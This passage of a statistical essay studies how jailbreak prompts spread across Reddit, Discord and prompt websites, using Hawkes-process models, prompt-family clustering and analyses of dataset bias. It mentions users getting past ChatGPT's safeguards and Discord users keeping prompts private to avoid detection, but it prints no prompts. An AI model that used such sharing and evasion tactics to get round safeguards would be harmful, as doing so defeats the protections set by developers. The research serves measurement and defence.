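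Researchers can try to correct for this by measuring what people have in common, but they may miss a relevant trait. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of a messaging network on 46 recorded characteristics to examine how an online service spread among them. They consider it a high-quality study, but point out that any relevant trait missing from the 46 could still inflate the estimate of contagion.

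They also suggest dividing people into two groups at random, ignoring who knows whom, and testing whether one group's past behaviour helps predict the other's. Averaging the results over many random divisions should reveal influence without confounding it with homophily. This wouldn't work for jailbreak posts around a launch, because the launch affects both groups.

### How much a missing cause matters

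Reinhart and Greenhouse used 100 simulations of crime to measure the effect of leaving a cause out of the model. Two features of each neighbourhood affected its crime rate, and the researchers fitted the model with both features and then with only the first. Leaving out the second raised the estimated number of crimes triggered by each crime by an average of 0.18. It also made the effect of each crime seem to last 70% longer.

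The Pittsburgh burglaries mentioned earlier show a similar pattern. The estimate of 0.59 further burglaries had a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.64. When population density was the only information about each neighbourhood, the estimate was 0.76, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.81. The intervals don't overlap, because a confidence interval allows for chance but not for a missing cause. A narrow interval around an estimate for jailbreak posts wouldn't rule out a missing cause either.

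Even 0.59 may be too high. When Reinhart and Greenhouse compared the expected and actual number of burglaries over time, they saw the same kind of mismatch as in simulations with a missing feature. In one of those simulations, the fitted model's expected count was only 350 when the 500th event occurred. Checking the fit revealed a problem here, though it didn't in the futures test, so the check is still worth doing.

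Differences between people can have the same effect as differences between neighbourhoods. In simulations for *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures*, ignoring differences in patients' background rates tended to raise the estimated branching ratio and make the effect of each seizure seem to last longer. On a jailbreak forum, posts from a few people who post often on their own initiative could look like responses to other posts.

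### Recovering a hidden cause

Researchers can sometimes detect a cause that they haven't recorded. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (Jin and Huang, 2025) presents a method for doing this when several streams of events may share a hidden source. The method divides time into short intervals and counts the events of each type in each one. In a Hawkes process, each count is approximately a weighted sum of earlier counts plus random noise. If one hidden stream drives two visible ones, its past affects both in the same proportions at every delay. The method looks for the pattern this leaves in the covariances between the visible streams.

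They tested the method on alarms from a mobile phone network, where experts had already worked out which types of alarm caused which. They took five types of alarm from one device and removed one type from the data. The method correctly inferred that a hidden source was driving two of the remaining four.

For jailbreak posts, the visible streams could be Reddit, Discord, X and a prompt-sharing website, and the hidden one could be a private chat group. This is a real answer to the claim that hidden causes can never be found, but it relies on strong assumptions:

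- The whole system is stationary, so its background rates and strengths of influence stay the same over time.
- Every influence has the same pattern of delays and differs only in strength.
- Each hidden source affects at least two visible streams, through paths with the same number of hidden steps.
- Different influences don't happen to cancel out in a way that hides the pattern.

The first two are doubtful for jailbreak posts. Launches can change how much people post and copy, and platforms change their rules. The second would require people to react to a message in a private group about as quickly as they copy a public post, with the same delays on every platform. Releases are an even worse fit than private groups, since there are perhaps a dozen a year and companies schedule them for their own reasons. Jin and Huang also found that detecting hidden sources typically takes more data than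 working out the links between visible streams. The method can't be used on a record of a single forum.

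## What counts as a copy of a jailbreak

A Hawkes model fitted to posting times doesn't use the text of the posts. The text can be much better evidence of copying, but anyone who uses it must first decide which kinds of resemblance count, and that decision can change $n$ a lot.

### Reposts, variants and rediscoveries

Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak prompt. One reader pastes it elsewhere unchanged, and another edits it to suit a different model. A third borrows the idea but writes a new prompt. Somebody who has never seen the original writes a similar one. The original author posts an improved version, and a user comments that the old version no longer works.

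Unchanged reposts, edited variants and prompts that borrow only the idea all clearly result from copying, although the last are hard to recognise. An independent rediscovery doesn't count as copying, however similar its text is. A comment that shares no prompt isn't a jailbreak post, so it shouldn't enter the record.

An author's revision of their own jailbreak is harder to classify. The author may have planned it, or may have reacted to complaints, since Shen and colleagues found that comments under jailbreak posts often discuss whether the prompt works. Either way, the revision doesn't show that one person copied another. Deleting a post before anyone reads it stops strangers from copying it, but probably doesn't stop its author from revising it. It therefore makes sense to count revisions separately.

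Many jailbreak prompts could be new versions of the poster's own earlier ones. In Shen and colleagues' collection, 803 accounts shared about 1,320 of the 1,405 prompts. Of these accounts, 632 shared only one prompt, so the other 171 shared about 690. Roughly 520 prompts therefore came from accounts that had already posted one. Some of these were probably unrelated prompts or copies of other people's, but 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average.

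To see how the definition affects $n$, take an invented record of 100 jailbreak posts:

- 30 new prompts unrelated to any earlier post
- 10 unchanged reposts by other people
- 25 edited variants by other people
- 10 new prompts that borrow an earlier idea
- 15 revisions by the original authors
- 10 independent rediscoveries

If every chain has ended, $n$ is simply the share of posts that count as offspring.

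| What counts as offspring | Number of offspring | $n$ | Average chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reposts only | 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 posts |
| Reposts and edited variants | 35 | 0.35 | 1.5 posts |
| The same, plus borrowed ideas | 45 | 0.45 | 1.8 posts |
| The same, plus authors' revisions | 60 | 0.60 | 2.5 posts |
| The same, plus rediscoveries (by mistake) | 70 | 0.70 | 3.3 posts |

A moderator who wants to know how much people copy each other needs the value 0.45. If the record also included 200 comments that only discuss the prompts, and we counted them as offspring along with the 60 reposts, variants, borrowed ideas and revisions, $n$ would be 260/300, or 0.87. Removing duplicate texts, a common step in cleaning such data, would lower $n$ from 0.45 to 0.39, because without the 10 unchanged reposts, 35 of the remaining 90 posts are copies of other people's work.

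Posting times alone can't separate revisions from copies by other people, but account names can help. *Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (2014) describes a Hawkes process with one stream of events per user. It has a number for how strongly each user influences each other user, and one for how strongly each user's own activity prompts more of it. With 803 accounts, that makes about 645,000 numbers, far too many to estimate from 1,405 prompts even if most are zero. A more practical version would have two numbers, one for follow-ups by the same person and one for follow-ups by anyone else.

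### Grouping prompts into families

Shen and colleagues grouped their prompts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A common way to convert this distance $d$ into a similarity score is to compare it with the length of the longer text:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

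Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three changes, and "sitting" has seven letters, so the two words score 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. Short texts can easily score this high by chance, but long ones rarely do. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept 0.457% of possible links, or about 4,500.

They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide this network into families with many links inside them and few between them. The algorithm looks for a division with high modularity:

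$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total weight of all links, $L_c$ is the weight of the links inside family $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the link weights of its members, which counts each internal link twice. The squared term is the share of links we would expect inside the family if the links were random. The division had 131 families and a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 families, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. But all four started from the same links, so their agreement doesn't show that 0.5 was the right threshold.

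At most 1,274 of the 1,405 prompts (91%) could be copies of an earlier prompt in the same family, because the first prompt in each of the 131 families has no earlier member in the record. The true number could be much lower, because a prompt's author may not have seen any earlier prompt in its family. A stricter threshold would produce smaller families and leave fewer possible copies.

The method can also miss real copies. With the similarity formula above, a post that contains an entire earlier prompt but is more than twice as long scores below 0.5. Among the largest families, prompts in the earliest averaged 426 tokens (words or pieces of words), and prompts in another, which appeared a month later, averaged 934. A typical pair, with one prompt from each family, would score below the threshold even if the longer prompt contained all of the shorter one, so the two families could still have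 a common origin. The method would also miss most translations and most prompts that borrow only an idea.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each small family's prompts across two forums, servers or websites over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing and adapting prompts that work, while the others soon disappear.

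That is plausible, but larger families would last longer even without copying, because a larger group of posts is more likely to include both an early one and a late one. Two posts on random dates in a year are about four months apart on average, while 20 such posts span almost 11 months. A Hawkes model that treats each family separately also can't estimate $n$ for the small families, because they have fewer than nine posts each.

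### From one platform to another

Shen and colleagues found that prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and later elsewhere. The earliest large family seems to have taken a month, from 8 January to 9 February 2023, to get from its first Reddit forum to other forums and Discord. But the collection has no prompts at all from before February for seven of the 12 places with dated prompts, so part of that delay may only reflect when those records begin.

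Families usually appeared on websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Vetting may account for part of that delay, because the website JailbreakChat briefly checked uploaded prompts before adding them, according to Piet and colleagues. The person who uploaded a prompt may also have written it, in which case its appearance on the website doesn't show that anyone else copied it. Two of the 11 largest families appeared only on the website FlowGPT.

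One family spread unusually slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the Discord comments and found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They think the delay may have been intentional. The requests are indirect evidence of copying, because people have little reason to make them unless they expect others to pass prompts on. A Hawkes model with a fast-fading kernel would count the first Reddit post in this family as background, even though it was a late copy.

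The best argument that similar prompts are copies is their length. The average jailbreak prompt in the collection has 555 tokens, and two people are very unlikely to independently write hundreds of the same words in the same order. Long shared passages can therefore rule out independent rediscovery, which posting times alone can't do. If one version appeared weeks before the other, the later author probably copied the earlier post or its source.

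But two texts with a similarity of 0.5 can still differ a lot, and a later post can resemble an earlier one even if its author never saw it. This can happen in at least three ways. Both authors may have filled in the same well-known template. Both may have copied a prompt from a private server that the record doesn't cover. Or a developer may have blocked a popular prompt, and many people may have made the same obvious repair within days. The repaired versions would resemble each other more than they resembled the original, so the later ones would look like copies of the first. In all three cases people reused existing text, but deleting the earlier public post would not have prevented the later one.

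Delays between platforms are also weak evidence of copying when posts match only in subject. *Cross Platform Narrative Prediction Leveraging Platform Invariant Discourse Networks* studies content that appears on one platform and then on others hours, days or weeks later. It links users who engage with similar narratives and finds that these links help predict who will adopt a narrative next, "even without direct cross-platform influence". Similar jailbreaks could likewise appear on Reddit and Discord at different times without one platform directly influencing the other.

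### A Hawkes process with several streams

To estimate how much copying happens within and between platforms, we can give each platform its own stream of posts. This is a multivariate Hawkes process. The rate of posts on platform $k$ is

$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k(t) + \sum_j n_{jk}\sum_{t_i^{(j)}<t} h_{jk}\big(t-t_i^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $t_i^{(j)}$ is the time of a post on platform $j$, and $n_{jk}$ is the average number of posts on platform $k$ that one post on platform $j$ directly prompts. The kernel $h_{jk}$ describes the timing of those follow-ups for each pair of platforms, so copying from Discord to Reddit can be slower than copying within Reddit. Each platform has its own background rate, $\mu_k(t)$.

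The values of $n_{jk}$ form a matrix. Suppose they are as follows for two platforms:

| | Direct follow-ups on Reddit | Direct follow-ups on Discord |
|---|---|---|
| One Reddit post | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One Discord post | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A Discord post directly prompts 0.3 Reddit posts, but its total effect on Reddit is larger, because those posts have follow-ups and so do its follow-ups on Discord. Adding up all generations works as it did for a single stream, with a matrix $N$ in place of $n$:

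$$I + N + N^2 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.22 & 0.37 \\ 1.11 & 1.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the original posts. The bottom row shows that one original Discord post leads to an average of 1.11 posts on Reddit and 1.85 on Discord, including itself. The spectral radius of $N$, which plays the role of $n$, is 0.63. It is below 1, so the chains die out.

The number of links grows with the square of the number of streams. If we treated each of the 12 places with dated prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection as a stream, we would have to estimate 144 values of $n_{jk}$, or about one for every ten prompts, in addition to the background rates and delays. Combining the places into three streams, Reddit, Discord and websites, would reduce the 144 values to nine.

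### News links

In *The Web Centipede*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) used this method to study how links to news articles spread. Their eight streams were Twitter, six Reddit forums and /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They compared 45 mainstream news sites with 54 "alternative" ones, including Breitbart and Infowars, from June 2016 to February 2017.

Each of the 7,725 links had its own model, in which one post could prompt others for up to 12 hours. Windows of 6, 24 and 48 hours gave similar results. On average, a tweet with a mainstream link directly prompted 0.11 further tweets with the same link, and a tweet with an alternative link prompted 0.16. These values are probably far too low for Twitter as a whole, because the data contained only 1% of tweets and so missed most follow-ups.

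They calculated one community's contribution to another by multiplying its estimated influence per post by its number of posts, then dividing by the number of posts in the receiving community. Each post with an alternative link on The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, prompted about 0.08 tweets with alternative links. The forum had 7,797 of these posts and Twitter had 23,172 of these tweets, so The_Donald accounted for about 2.7% of the tweets. /pol/ accounted for 2.0%. Together, the seven communities other than Twitter accounted for about 8% of tweets with alternative links and 17% of those with mainstream links.

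These percentages may be unreliable because each model had 64 influence values to estimate from only about 20 posts on average. Apart from Twitter's influence on itself, every average value was between 0.044 and 0.080 for both kinds of news. The communities are very different, so such similar values suggest that the assumptions built into the Bayesian fit largely determined the results.

The sample also favoured links that had spread, because Zannettou and colleagues chose links that appeared on Twitter, on /pol/ and on at least one of the six Reddit forums. More than 80% of all the links appeared on only one platform. The model also gave each link a constant background rate in each community, so it could have counted independent shares of a new article as influence.

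A shared jailbreak prompt is in one respect better evidence of copying than a shared news link. Thousands of people can find the same article on a newspaper's website, but most jailbreak prompts probably have no comparable central source. Prompts on sites such as JailbreakChat are exceptions, because visitors can copy them without seeing the original post.

### Memes

Memes are a closer parallel to jailbreak prompts, because people alter them as they pass them on. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) gave each image a 64-bit fingerprint that small edits change only a little. They grouped images with similar fingerprints and matched further images to a group if no more than eight bits differed. They named the groups using an online meme encyclopedia, after removing screenshots of posts that merely commented on a meme. A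 jailbreak study would likewise have to separate posts that share a prompt from posts that discuss one.

They fitted a Hawkes process to each of about 12,600 groups, together containing more than 3 million posts on /pol/, The_Donald, the rest of Reddit, Twitter and the social network Gab. They then traced each post back to the community where its chain probably began. If a meme goes from /pol/ to Reddit and then to Twitter, this method can attribute the Twitter post to /pol/, whereas the 2017 method attributed it only to Reddit.

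For every 100 memes posted on The_Donald, about 46 posts in the other communities traced back to it. The figure for /pol/ was only about 4. But /pol/ had 19 times as many meme posts, so it accounted for more posts elsewhere in total, roughly 69,000 compared with 38,000 for The_Donald. HawkesRank (Sornette, Luo and Lera, 2026) measures influence by modeling both what a source contributes by itself and how much others amplify it.

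Shared outside causes may also partly explain the meme results. Political memes peaked on Reddit and /pol/ around the 2016 US election. Every community except Gab had a higher estimated influence on the others for political memes than for other memes, and for Reddit, Twitter and /pol/ it was about twice as high. People may pass on political memes more often, but communities reacting separately to the election could produce the same pattern.

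The selection of memes also favoured some communities. Zannettou and colleagues built the groups only from images on /pol/, The_Donald and Gab, and then looked for matches on Twitter and the rest of Reddit, so they missed memes that circulated only there. A jailbreak study that built its families from Reddit posts and then searched Discord for matches would be biased towards Reddit in the same way.

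The main limitation of these results for separating copying from reactions to releases is that they describe movement between communities. The meme study attributes 97% of posts on /pol/ to /pol/ itself, but this figure combines background posts with copies of earlier posts on the board, so it doesn't show how many were copies. Similarly, if most jailbreak posts on Reddit were found to originate there, their authors could still have been copying each other or reacting to a new model.

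Matching posts by topic instead of by text makes shared causes even harder to rule out. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) used a Hawkes process to estimate how Russian news sites and 732 Telegram channels influenced each other's choice of topics. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the number of posts on those channels more than quadrupled. Many writers could have taken up the same topic without reading each other. A jailbreak study that matched prompts by idea would have the same problem after a model launch.

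### Posts about tariffs

More recently, Amure and Agarwal (*Social Network Analysis and Mining*, 2026) studied posts about US tariffs, a subject with an obvious outside cause. They modelled posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from January to May 2025 with a multivariate Hawkes process, and used a separate equation for how exposure to the posts turns into active engagement.

Their abstract reports 11,218 posts from TikTok, 12,252 from X and 30,493 each from Instagram and YouTube. The identical counts may be a mistake. The abstract also gives a value of 0.523 for the branching matrix, apparently its spectral radius, well below the threshold of 1. In a single stream, chains would then average about 2.1 posts. The strongest influence ran from platforms for short or immediate posts to those for longer commentary.

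They also trained the engagement equation on the first part of each record and predicted the rest accurately. This supports using the equation to forecast engagement, but doesn't test whether posts on one platform caused posts on another.

The apparent direction of influence may simply reflect how long each kind of content takes to produce. Agarwal and Subedi note in *Symbolic Framing Meets Diffusion Modeling* that the expansion of US tariffs in 2025 set off widespread discussion on social media. A short post about a new tariff takes minutes to write, while a long video may take days to make, so short posts would tend to come first even if everyone had reacted independently to the same announcement. Prompt websites may likewise trail Reddit and Discord because collecting and vetting prompts takes longer than posting one.

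## What the surviving records contain and what they lose

A Hawkes fit needs a dated list of jailbreak posts with as few gaps as possible. The three public collections that look suitable were built to study prompts or test defences, not to count posts. What they include and leave out can raise or lower the estimated branching ratio $n$.

### Prompts from 14 sources

The 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected are the best starting point. They run from December 2022 to December 2023 and come from six Discord servers (469 prompts), three websites (509), three Reddit forums (425) and two existing datasets (2). All but the two prompts from existing datasets come from sources with dates.

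Shen and colleagues relied mainly on users' labels to find jailbreak prompts. On two of the Reddit forums, they considered only submissions tagged as jailbreaks or something similar, but on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they considered every submission. They then searched for the standard layouts people use to share prompts, and two of the researchers checked the results. This produced 176 prompts from 163,549 submissions on r/ChatGPT, and 225 from 1,602 on r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

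The search would miss a prompt if its author hadn't tagged it or had formatted it unusually. It also left out comments, so if someone replied to a Reddit post with an edited version of its prompt, that copy isn't in the record. Leaving out comments probably makes $n$ too low, because they are an obvious place to post a follow-up to a jailbreak.

The account names are of limited use. Most accounts shared only one jailbreak, which leaves hardly any history for estimating how often each person posts spontaneously. Someone who posts their own prompt under different names on Reddit and Discord would also look like two people, one copying the other.

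### Samples drawn from vote counts

The benchmark by Piet and colleagues contains about 3,900 dated jailbreaks from February to December 2023, but 3,000 of them are simulated.

The simulation starts from JailbreakChat, the website where visitors voted on prompts. Piet and colleagues found 188 archived copies of the site, spread unevenly over 305 days, so at least 117 days had none. They filled in the missing vote counts by drawing straight lines between the known ones. They then picked ten jailbreaks at random for each day. On average, half the picks were weighted towards prompts with many votes and half towards prompts gaining votes quickly.

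This is a reasonable way to imitate what people might have typed into a chatbot, but the samples aren't posts. Every sampled day has exactly ten of them, so a Hawkes model fitted to the daily counts would show no copying even if it had occurred. The dates are also unreliable, because the simulation treats a prompt as new on the day its votes peaked, which may be long after someone uploaded it.

The other jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' data. Piet and colleagues report starting with 3,219 prompts, more than twice the 1,405 in the original study. Anyone fitting a model would first have to explain that difference, because any posts listed more than once would look like instant copies and raise $n$.

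Piet and colleagues had 2,674 prompts after removing entries that matched in source and time. They kept 938 that they considered universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that people can combine with many requests. The prompts they dropped included 1,036 single-purpose role-play scenarios from the website FlowGPT. This selection makes sense for training a detector, but people have more reason to copy a prompt they can reuse, so $n$ is probably higher among the 938 than among jailbreak posts in general.

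### A search that learns from what it finds

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that searched for jailbreaks and similar attacks from January to May 2025. The system produced 352 candidates, 312 of them readable. Removing prompts that were too similar in meaning to another left 198: 85 from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 15 from security forums.

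The 114 prompts removed as near-duplicates are the ones most likely to be copies. If those 114 were the only copies, $n$ would be 114/312, or 0.37, before the removal and 0 afterwards. The system is supposed to record where each duplicate came from, so it may be possible to restore them.

Other parts of the design raise the estimate of $n$. On Reddit, the system gave priority to threads with many comments relative to their upvotes, which are the threads where people responded most. To see how much such a preference can matter, suppose that $n$ is really 0.3 and a collector keeps only chains with at least one follow-up. The average chain then has 2.7 posts instead of 1.4, which corresponds to $n = 0.62$. Comments aren't jailbreak posts, so the real effect may well be smaller.

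The system also searched more after it found something. When it discovered a new jailbreak term on one platform, it began looking for that term on all the others. A find on Discord could therefore increase the number of posts it recorded on Reddit, even if nobody on Reddit had seen the Discord post and the actual number of Reddit posts hadn't changed. In a Hawkes fit, this would look like copying from Discord to Reddit.

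Gasmi and colleagues designed the system to follow prompts over time, but they describe these results as a snapshot. They covered only public forums in English, and although they also monitored X, none of the 198 prompts came from there. Shen and colleagues' only material from X was in a set of 50 prompts taken from images, and none of those 50 were jailbreaks. So none of the three collections would show how jailbreaks spread on X.

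### Larger collections without post dates

More recent collections are much bigger but no more useful for this purpose. *SoK* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its five columns cover each prompt's text (in two columns), label, source and tactic, but not its date. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) provides 114,000 jailbreaks, but it generated them by applying 912 strategies to 125 starting requests. Nobody appears to have published a collection of dated jailbreak posts from 2026.

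Chatbot conversation logs are another possible source. *RAW* (2026) compares two large datasets of them. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps and no way to recognise a returning user, while WildChat includes a timestamp and the user's hashed IP address for each conversation.

A newer version of WildChat runs from March 2023 to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the numbers of conversations and distinct addresses in its later months. The spikes came from automated use, with large numbers of prompts built on the same template for tasks such as translation. Fitting a Hawkes process to all of these conversations could easily lead to the wrong conclusion that earlier conversations triggered later ones during the spikes.

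Even without the spikes, these conversations would show when people used jailbreaks, not when they posted them. Other users can't normally see a conversation, so they can't copy a prompt from it.

### Longer prompts after ChatGPT updates

Shen and colleagues report one pattern that seems to connect jailbreaks with releases. The average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, the same months in which OpenAI introduced more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security.

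People may have needed longer prompts to get past the new safeguards. When Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts on the version released on 6 November, 39 worked less than 10% of the time. Users whose prompts had stopped working had reason to look for new ones.

But average length doesn't measure the number of posts. If a forum gets 100 jailbreak posts averaging 500 tokens in one month and ten averaging 1,000 tokens in the next, the average length doubles while the number of posts falls by 90%. We also can't tell from monthly averages whether the longer prompts appeared before or after an update. March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, was not one of the peak months for average length.

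The September peak could also reflect a change in where the prompts came from. From that month on, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts in the collection, whereas Reddit and Discord had supplied most of them before. Piet and colleagues found that many of the FlowGPT prompts were long role-play stories, so a larger share of prompts from FlowGPT could by itself have raised the average.

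*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* measured the toxicity of messages over time in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The chatbot's responses became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the study attributes to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The toxicity of users' messages hardly changed.

Toxicity is a poor measure of jailbreaking, so we can't reliably detect a wave of jailbreaking around an update by checking whether users' messages became more toxic. When Piet and colleagues checked 1,200 WildChat prompts that had produced toxic output in their own test, they found only 54 jailbreaks. The toxicity study also limited how many conversations of each type it analysed, so its sample can't show whether the number of attempts rose. The study is good evidence that updates changed the chatbot's responses,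 but it provides little evidence about whether they led to more jailbreak posts.

### How random loss hides copying

Every record misses some posts. The simplest case is thinning, in which each post has the same probability $p$ of being in the record, independently of the others. Suppose the complete counts per time window have mean $M$ and variance $V$. The surviving counts then have mean $pM$ and variance

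$$p^2V + p(1-p)M$$

The second term is the extra randomness from losing some posts and not others. Dividing by the new mean gives the dispersion ratio of the surviving posts:

$$D_{\text{observed}} = 1 + p\,(D - 1)$$

where $D = V/M$ is the ratio for the complete record. For long windows and a constant background, $n = 0.8$ gives $D = 25$, as calculated earlier. If only 10% of posts survive, the ratio falls to $1 + 0.1 \times 24 = 3.4$. Someone who took the record to be complete would then estimate

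$$n = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{3.4}} \approx 0.46$$

| Share of posts in the record | Dispersion ratio if $n = 0.8$ | Estimated $n$ (true value 0.8) | Estimated $n$ (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 7 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.24 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Losing posts at random doesn't change the share that are copies. With $n = 0.8$, about 80% of the surviving posts are still copies, but when only 10% of posts survive, most of the posts they copied are missing. The estimate of $n$ still stays well above zero because posts from the same chain cluster in time, even when the posts linking them are lost.

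Lost records can also have a large effect on a full Hawkes fit. Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, simulated crimes in Bogotá and removed some to match the city's victimisation and reporting rates. They then fitted a Hawkes process as if the remaining crimes were the complete record. Their parameters work out to 0.94 direct follow-ups per crime in the full simulation, but only about 0.27 in the fit. The fitted average delay before a follow-up was about five times too long. A similar error for jailbreaks would make copying look rarer and slower than it is.

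### Sources that start and stop

A record that gains or loses whole sources has the opposite problem. Shen and colleagues date the earliest and latest prompts from each source, whether or not they are jailbreaks, and the dates show how much the coverage changed.

| Month | Sources with dated prompts |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 4 |
| February 2023 | 9 |
| April 2023 | 12 |
| June 2023 | 10 |
| August 2023 | 9 |
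| October 2023 | 7 |
| December 2023 | 4 |

Suppose a forum gets two jailbreak posts a day all year and nobody copies anyone. Halfway through the year, a researcher adds an equally busy second forum to the record, which raises the total from two posts a day to four. With 30-day windows, the combined record has a dispersion ratio of 11, which corresponds to $n = 0.70$ even though the true value is 0.

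The growth in coverage is particularly hard to correct for because it coincided with the launch of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The number of sources rose from nine in February to 12 in April. More posts in those months could mean that people were reacting to GPT-4, that they were copying each other, or that the collection covered more places. Some of the growth in sources may have been real, since people may open new forums when interest rises.

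Using only sources that lasted the whole period would avoid this problem but leave just 472 jailbreaks, because only FlowGPT and one Discord server have prompts from both December 2022 and December 2023. Nine sources cover April to September 2023, but that period excludes both the GPT-4 launch and the November update. Giving each source its own background rate and counting it only while it was active might be a better compromise.

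A change in how researchers obtain posts can have the same effect as a new forum. Shen and colleagues took Reddit submissions from the Pushshift archive until March 2023 and from the ArcticShift archive after that. If one archive was more complete than the other, the number of posts would seem to change in the month GPT-4 came out.

Platforms have since made such records harder to extend. PiunikaWeb reported on 18 December 2025 that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak that morning, and that a notice on the forum cited Rule 8. Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, a repost of text from WIRED magazine, also names the forum and says it broke the rule "don't break the site". The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper that also relied on WIRED, says users of the banned forum had been exchanging prompts for making sexualised images of women. The ban is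 therefore well supported, but the exact date comes only from PiunikaWeb.

That forum supplied more than half of the Reddit jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection. A record that continued past the ban would show a sudden drop on Reddit and perhaps a rise on Discord, where some users went. Both changes could raise the estimate of $n$ in a model that assumes a constant background rate on each platform. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories, and that X could close the accounts of people who broke its new rule against jailbreaking. Users who fear losing their accounts may stop posting or avoid obvious keywords, so later records could miss a growing share of posts.

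### Deleted and private posts

Scattered deletions lower $n$, as other random losses do. But if a researcher collects a forum's posts all at once, the older ones have had more time to disappear. Posting then seems to increase towards the collection date even if the rate was constant, which can push $n$ up. Checking the forum every hour, as Gasmi and colleagues' system did, would avoid most of this.

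Private servers can bias the estimate either way. Shen and colleagues looked at the 20 largest servers that a public directory listed for the keyword "ChatGPT" and found six with channels for collecting prompts. They took posts only from those channels, so prompts shared elsewhere on Discord are missing. A fit would probably count a single public copy of a private prompt as background. But if five people post public copies within two days, the fit might count the last four as copies of the first.

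### Repairing coarse dates

Some records give only the date of a post or the number of posts per day. Daily counts may be good enough for studying slow copying, but they hide most of the order of events when copying is fast. With an exponential kernel, 88% of direct follow-ups appear on the same calendar day as the original if copying takes three hours on average, 37% if it takes a day, and 9% if it takes five days.

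Calculating the usual likelihood requires the exact time of each post, because the rate jumps after each one. With daily counts, we would have to average over every possible arrangement of posts within each day. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) explains that no formula exists for this average.

One way around the problem replaces the jumping rate with its average over all the histories the model could produce. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) calls the result a mean behaviour Poisson process. In the notation used so far, its rate is

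$$\xi(t) = \mu + n\int_0^t \xi(s)\,h(t-s)\,ds$$

This rate doesn't depend on when the actual posts appeared. If $C_i$ is the number of posts on day $i$ and $\Xi_i$ is the number the model expects, the quantity to maximise is simply

$$\sum_i \left(C_i \log \Xi_i - \Xi_i\right)$$

However, the method estimates copying only from the average posting rate and ignores how posts bunch together. With a constant background, that rate settles at $\mu/(1-n)$. Except for a short period at the start, the method therefore can't distinguish a forum with 0.4 background posts a day and $n = 0.8$ from one with two background posts a day and no copying. A launch provides more information, but only if the analyst already knows how quickly people react to launches without being prompted by other posts.

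Other methods do use the bunching. *Spectral estimation of Hawkes processes from count data* (Cheysson and Lang, 2020) estimates the parameters from how counts in different windows vary together. It assumes the process is stationary, so neither the background nor $n$ can change after a release. *A Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (2020) simulates exact times that agree with the counts and fits the model to those. The neural-network approach learns to estimate the parameters from counts. The last two methods depend on the assumed background and kernel, so they can recover lost detail only if those assumptions are right.

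Some platforms may also record exact times while others give only daily counts. *Modeling the Online Spread of Ideas in a Finite Attention Environment* (Calderon, 2024) presents a Hawkes model that can combine the two. It predicted the popularity of YouTube videos better than existing models. A jailbreak study could use it to combine Discord messages with daily counts from a website, but good predictions of popularity wouldn't show that the model had separated copying from outside causes.

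All of these methods assume that the counts are complete, and better handling of the dates can't recover missing posts.

### Repairing gaps

Missing posts cause a similar mathematical problem, because we know neither when they appeared nor how many there were. *ABC Learning of Hawkes Processes with Missing or Noisy Event Times* (2020) avoids calculating the likelihood by simulating complete records with many parameter values, damaging each one in the way the real record is thought to be damaged, and keeping the values that give the closest match. This requires an explicit description of the damage, such as "each post had a 10% chance of surviving".

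Das and colleagues take a similar approach with a pair of competing programs. One simulates incomplete records, and the other, a neural network, learns to distinguish them from the training data. In a test on the Bogotá simulation, the method correctly identified eight of the ten areas with the most reported crime. Across 27 combinations of true parameter values, it identified about three-quarters of these areas on average.

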